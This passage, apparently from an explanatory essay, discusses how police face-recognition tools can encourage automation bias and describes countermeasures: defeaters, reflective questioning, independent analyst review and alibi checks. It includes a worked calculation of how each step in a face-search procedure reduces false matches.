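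The other tool is the defeater, a built-in signal that a particular output may be wrong. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, who proposed it in 2025, distinguish two types. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the data behind an output, such as "this still is too blurred for a reliable search". A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, such as "this man was in prison on the day of the robbery". Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias because they show the user the contrary evidence. Unlike the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's experiment, a defeater appears only when there is something specific to check.

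Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people cannot defer to a reflection machine as they did to the old program, because it only asks questions and gives no answers. But a question can also suggest an answer. For example, "Could he have shaved since this photo?" might lead the detective to explain away a difference that should have made her doubt the match.

Users may come to treat a program's questions as a formality. One proposed remedy is to make the follow-up questions unpredictable and base them on what the user has written, but over time the user and the program may adapt to each other until the questions no longer challenge the user. Similarly, officers who see too many defeaters (reasons to doubt an output) may start to ignore them.

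Defeaters could also cause omission errors. A detective used to seeing contrary evidence flagged may assume there is none when no flag appears, even though the software has no access to the candidate's work records.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue for both tools but report no experiment of their own with either. They cite research suggesting that prompts to reflect can strengthen people's critical thinking. Stronger critical thinking may not lead to better decisions, so a test for policing would have to measure whether officers accepted fewer false matches without rejecting many more correct ones.

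A general rule that officers must use their judgement can also become a formality. In *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, Karanasios and Iannacci (2026) welcome the British police chiefs' principle that AI should support human judgement, not replace it, but warn that it can backfire if officers treat the software's recommendations as objective truth. The force can then present the software's conclusion as human judgement.

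Karanasios and Iannacci think officers have to trust and mistrust the software at the same time, and they recommend regularly training officers to question outputs. They draw on their then-unpublished work with English forces, and the article does not compare forces with and without a mandate. Their warning is a good reason to check what officers do under a mandate, but it doesn't show that mandates make decisions worse.

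### One face search, from query to arrest

Suppose a man robs a petrol station and a camera films his face. The table illustrates how a force could combine several of these measures in one procedure.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The detective records how the picture is connected to the robbery, what the man looks like and what would rule a candidate out | A picture of somebody else, as on a forged card | Features the camera did not show |
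| An analyst who knows nothing else about the case compares the faces, in random order and without scores, and may choose nobody | A choice that rank, score or a criminal record would have influenced | A close lookalike |
| A second analyst does the same without knowing the first result | A careless comparison | The same lookalike, if he convinces both analysts |
| The detective sees the score, the image quality and any contrary evidence in police records | A match near the threshold, or a man who was in prison at the time | Contrary evidence that the police do not hold |
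| She finds out where the candidate was and looks for evidence that does not depend on his face | A lookalike who was at work in another city | An innocent man who was at home alone |
| She writes down the evidence for and against him, and a supervisor reads it before she asks for a warrant | A weak case, or an alibi she forgot to mention | An alibi she conceals |

A rough calculation shows which steps matter most. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, one in twenty of the people sought was in the database. About 50 searches found the right person and 26 returned only strangers. Suppose each of these searches puts forward one candidate, and analysts make mistakes at the rates in the two-reviewer example. Suppose also that checking where the candidates were clears three quarters of the wrong ones and none of the right ones.

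| Candidates remaining | Right person | Wrong person | Share who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 50 | 26 | 66% |
| After both analysts | 43 | 11 | 80% |
| After checking where they were | 43 | 3 | 94% |

Without the second analyst, about 47 right candidates and 3 wrong ones would remain at the end. On these assumptions, she removes hardly any wrong candidates and rejects three or four right ones. The check on people's whereabouts removes many more wrong candidates, because looking like the robber has no bearing on where a man was that night. A force short of staff should therefore drop the second analyst before it drops that check.

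If each comparison takes ten minutes and each whereabouts check takes two hours, the full procedure needs about 25 hours of analysts' time and 108 hours of detectives' time for these 76 candidates. Analysts and detectives would spend most of that time on candidates who are the people in the pictures.

Nobody could establish the whereabouts of the three wrong candidates who remain. Having no alibi is not evidence of guilt, so the detective still needs something that ties a candidate to the robbery, such as a fingerprint or the stolen money. She should look for it before she shows his photo to a witness, who may pick him only because he resembles the robber. If she finds nothing, she should not arrest him, even though some robbers will go free as a result.

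Little of this procedure fits into the few seconds after a live alert, so most of the critical engagement has to happen during the stop, when the officer can compare the man's documents, height and age with the watchlist entry. She has to treat the match as unconfirmed even though the control room has approved it, and be free to let him go as soon as the evidence suggests he is not the person on the watchlist.
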